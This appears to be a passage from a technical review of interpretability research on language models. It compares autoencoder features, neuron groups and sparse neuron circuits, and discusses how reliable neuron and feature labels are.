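Fereidouni and colleagues compared much larger autoencoders with the models they came from. For each unit (a feature or a coordinate of the model's hidden state), they estimated the distribution of its activations on each of k concepts, f_1 to f_k, and measured how far apart the distributions were with a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance:

D = √((H(M) − (1/k) Σ_i H(f_i)) / log₂ k)

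M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy. D is 0 when the distributions are identical, because averaging them adds no entropy, and 1 when they don't overlap, because averaging them adds the maximum. A layer's separability score is the average of D over its units.

They also tested whether separation helps remove a concept, using their method of reducing each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B and its sparser autoencoder with about 65,000 features. The last two columns give the percentage-point drop in accuracy on the target concept and then on the others.

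| Dataset | Separability, model | Separability, autoencoder | Accuracy drops, model | Accuracy drops, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.60 | 28 / 5 | 58 / 28 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.71 | 36 / 1 | 62 / 2 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.45 | 7 / 2 | 27 / 4 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.68 | 13 / 1 | 41 / 1 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.62 | 9 / 1 | 54 / 3 |

On four of the five datasets, working with features took out much more of the target concept with little extra loss on the others. On the parts-of-speech dataset, it caused a loss of 28 points on the other concepts. The features still overlap. In a smaller autoencoder, all four parts of speech shared about 18% of the most active features, compared with 38% of the model's own coordinates.

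The separability scores somewhat exaggerate the difference between autoencoder features and coordinates of the hidden state. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from a single concept. Autoencoder features can qualify because they are often exactly zero, but hidden-state coordinates almost never are. Suppose a coordinate takes one range of values on sports news and a separate range on three other topics, with the same distribution for each of the three. It identifies sport perfectly, but its separability score, D, is only 0.64, while a feature that is active only on sport gets 1. The paper doesn't report how many features get a score of 1 because of this rule. The accuracy results are better evidence because they don't depend on it.

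A bigger limitation for neuron labels is that the comparison doesn't include MLP neurons. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect those to line up with concepts. The study gives good evidence that autoencoder features separate concepts better than those coordinates do, but MLP neurons might have done better than the coordinates.

### Groups of neurons that are active together

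Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, work directly with MLP neurons. They record a layer's activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per text position, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, with one weight per neuron. Each column of Y gives the amount of every feature at one text position. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because the entries of Z can be negative but those of Y cannot. Features can therefore only be added to the mixture, which tends to make them resemble parts of a whole. The algorithm starts from random values and improves Z and Y in turn. It keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero, so every feature is a limited group of neurons.

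For the illustrative neuron, one column of Z would ideally have large weights for neurons 1 and 3, and the corresponding row of Y would show the labeler which words in the corpus involved motorcycles. Multiplying the column by the layer's output weights also gives a list of words the group promotes, just as for a single neuron.

Shafran and colleagues tested features from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, using a test much like the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. More than three quarters of the features were a better match for sentences written to fit their labels than for neutral sentences. This is an easy standard to meet, but the results were comparable to those of large public autoencoders.

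The steering test, run on Llama and Gemma, amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o mini then rated how well the text expressed the feature's label and how fluent it was. The neuron groups scored higher than the autoencoder features in every layer tested, and they often matched or beat a supervised method that computes a direction from sentences known to express the concept.

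Part of that advantage may come from the size of the dictionaries. The steering test compared a set of 100 neuron groups with 100 features drawn at random from far larger autoencoders. A dictionary of 100 has to cover a layer with broad concepts, which may be easier to recognise in a short text than narrow ones. Autoencoders with only 100 features, trained on the same data, also did worse than the neuron groups, which suggests that dictionary size isn't the whole explanation. But Shafran and colleagues kept below 500 features, so nobody knows how the method performs with thousands. Barez and colleagues describe it as competitive in small-scale tests, with few systematic comparisons at large scale.

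Their experiment on days of the week is the most relevant to neuron labels. In GPT-2 Large, the features for Monday to Sunday shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six days by between 0.4 and 2.0. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered every other day by at least 2.2, which favours "Tuesday" over them just as raising it would.

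A neuron in the core belongs to seven features, yet "days of the week" could be a good label for it. The number of features that draw on a neuron therefore doesn't show how polysemantic it is. If the illustrative neuron belonged to the features for cars and motorcycles, it might contribute something that vehicles have in common, though carnivals would be harder to explain this way. The days experiment suggests checking for a common theme by amplifying the neurons that several features share and looking at the words they promote.

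### Small circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers have often built circuits from autoencoder features because they assumed that circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in Llama-3.1-8B.

Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the measure m is the difference between the two logits. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to m, kept the top contributors as the circuit, and set every other neuron to its average activation. They then computed

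faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the difference when all the neurons are at their averages. Suppose the intact model has a difference of 4 and m_none is 0. A circuit that produces 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving everything else intact. If the difference then falls to nearly zero, the circuit has left out little that matters.

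About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, so circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP's output instead of its neurons, and those coordinates needed circuits about 100 times larger. The comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues has a similar weakness.

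Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer to that question. They picked 23 that Choi and colleagues had given particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

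On most of 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state. An earlier audit of GPT-2 XL had found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

### One prompt or every prompt

Neurons can make good circuits without being good things to label. In the six-neuron code, neurons 1 and 3 account for everything the layer adds on a text about motorcycles, so a circuit of just those two is perfectly faithful, even though each has five unrelated meanings. The circuit is small because few concepts are active at once. It would be just as small for carnivals, with neuron 6 in place of neuron 3.

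Tracing an output on one prompt requires a neuron's activation on that prompt and its effect on the tokens in question. The neuron doesn't need to have a single meaning. If the illustrative neuron raises the logit of "motorcycle" after "He put on his helmet and got on his", it belongs in the explanation of that output, whatever it does elsewhere. Having a single meaning matters even less in the agreement task, because m involves only two tokens. A neuron that favoured "are" over "is" and also promoted words for carnivals would count as a useful part of the circuit.

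A label is meant to describe a neuron's behavior on all prompts, and the Dallas circuit gives less reason to trust labels for that purpose. One of the neurons in its "Dallas" group is labeled as responding primarily to Houston. On this prompt it evidently helps with Dallas, so the label is at best too narrow. Arora and colleagues could put it in the right group because they knew the prompt and could guess the neuron's role. Someone searching the labels for neurons about Dallas would have missed it.

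Labels also determined which part of the circuit became the explanation. The other 234 neurons also had a large influence on the answer but were not selected. If the illustrative neuron had been among the 257 and its label had named only the consumer electronics brand, it would probably have looked irrelevant to a question about state capitals, even if it was in the circuit because of one of its other themes. Arora and colleagues call for better neuron descriptions and for ways to group the neurons in a circuit.

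A single neuron is a reasonable unit for explaining one output if the explanation describes what the neuron does on that prompt. When people will use a label to search a model, monitor it or change its behaviour on new prompts, a group of neurons or a direction is a better unit if its label predicts more accurately on a wide range of text.

### Labels for features can fail too

The Arabic feature is one of the cleanest known, but its label still has imperfect recall and precision. The label's recall is 81%, meaning that 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active are Arabic. That share is only 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5, so the label would look almost perfect if judged only by top examples. The label also loses precision because the feature often doesn't fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where another feature fires instead.

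Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found ordinary text. An explainer would probably have labelled all three "base64", which is too broad for each. Similarly, a small dictionary might give the illustrative neuron a single feature for cars and motorcycles, while a large one might have a feature for each make.

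A feature's list of promoted words can be as mixed as a neuron's. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from different random weights and found a feature in each model that responds to an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE* in citations. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. The only token both strongly promoted was the full stop that comes next in such citations. The other effects were apparently interference, which does little harm because those tokens were already very unlikely in that position. Only one of either feature's top 50 tokens would help an explainer label it.

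Labeling features leaves out some of what the model does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with a reconstruction from their 4,096 features, the model lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. Their largest dictionary of features reduced that figure to 5.5%, but it had 131,072 features to label for a layer of 512 neurons.
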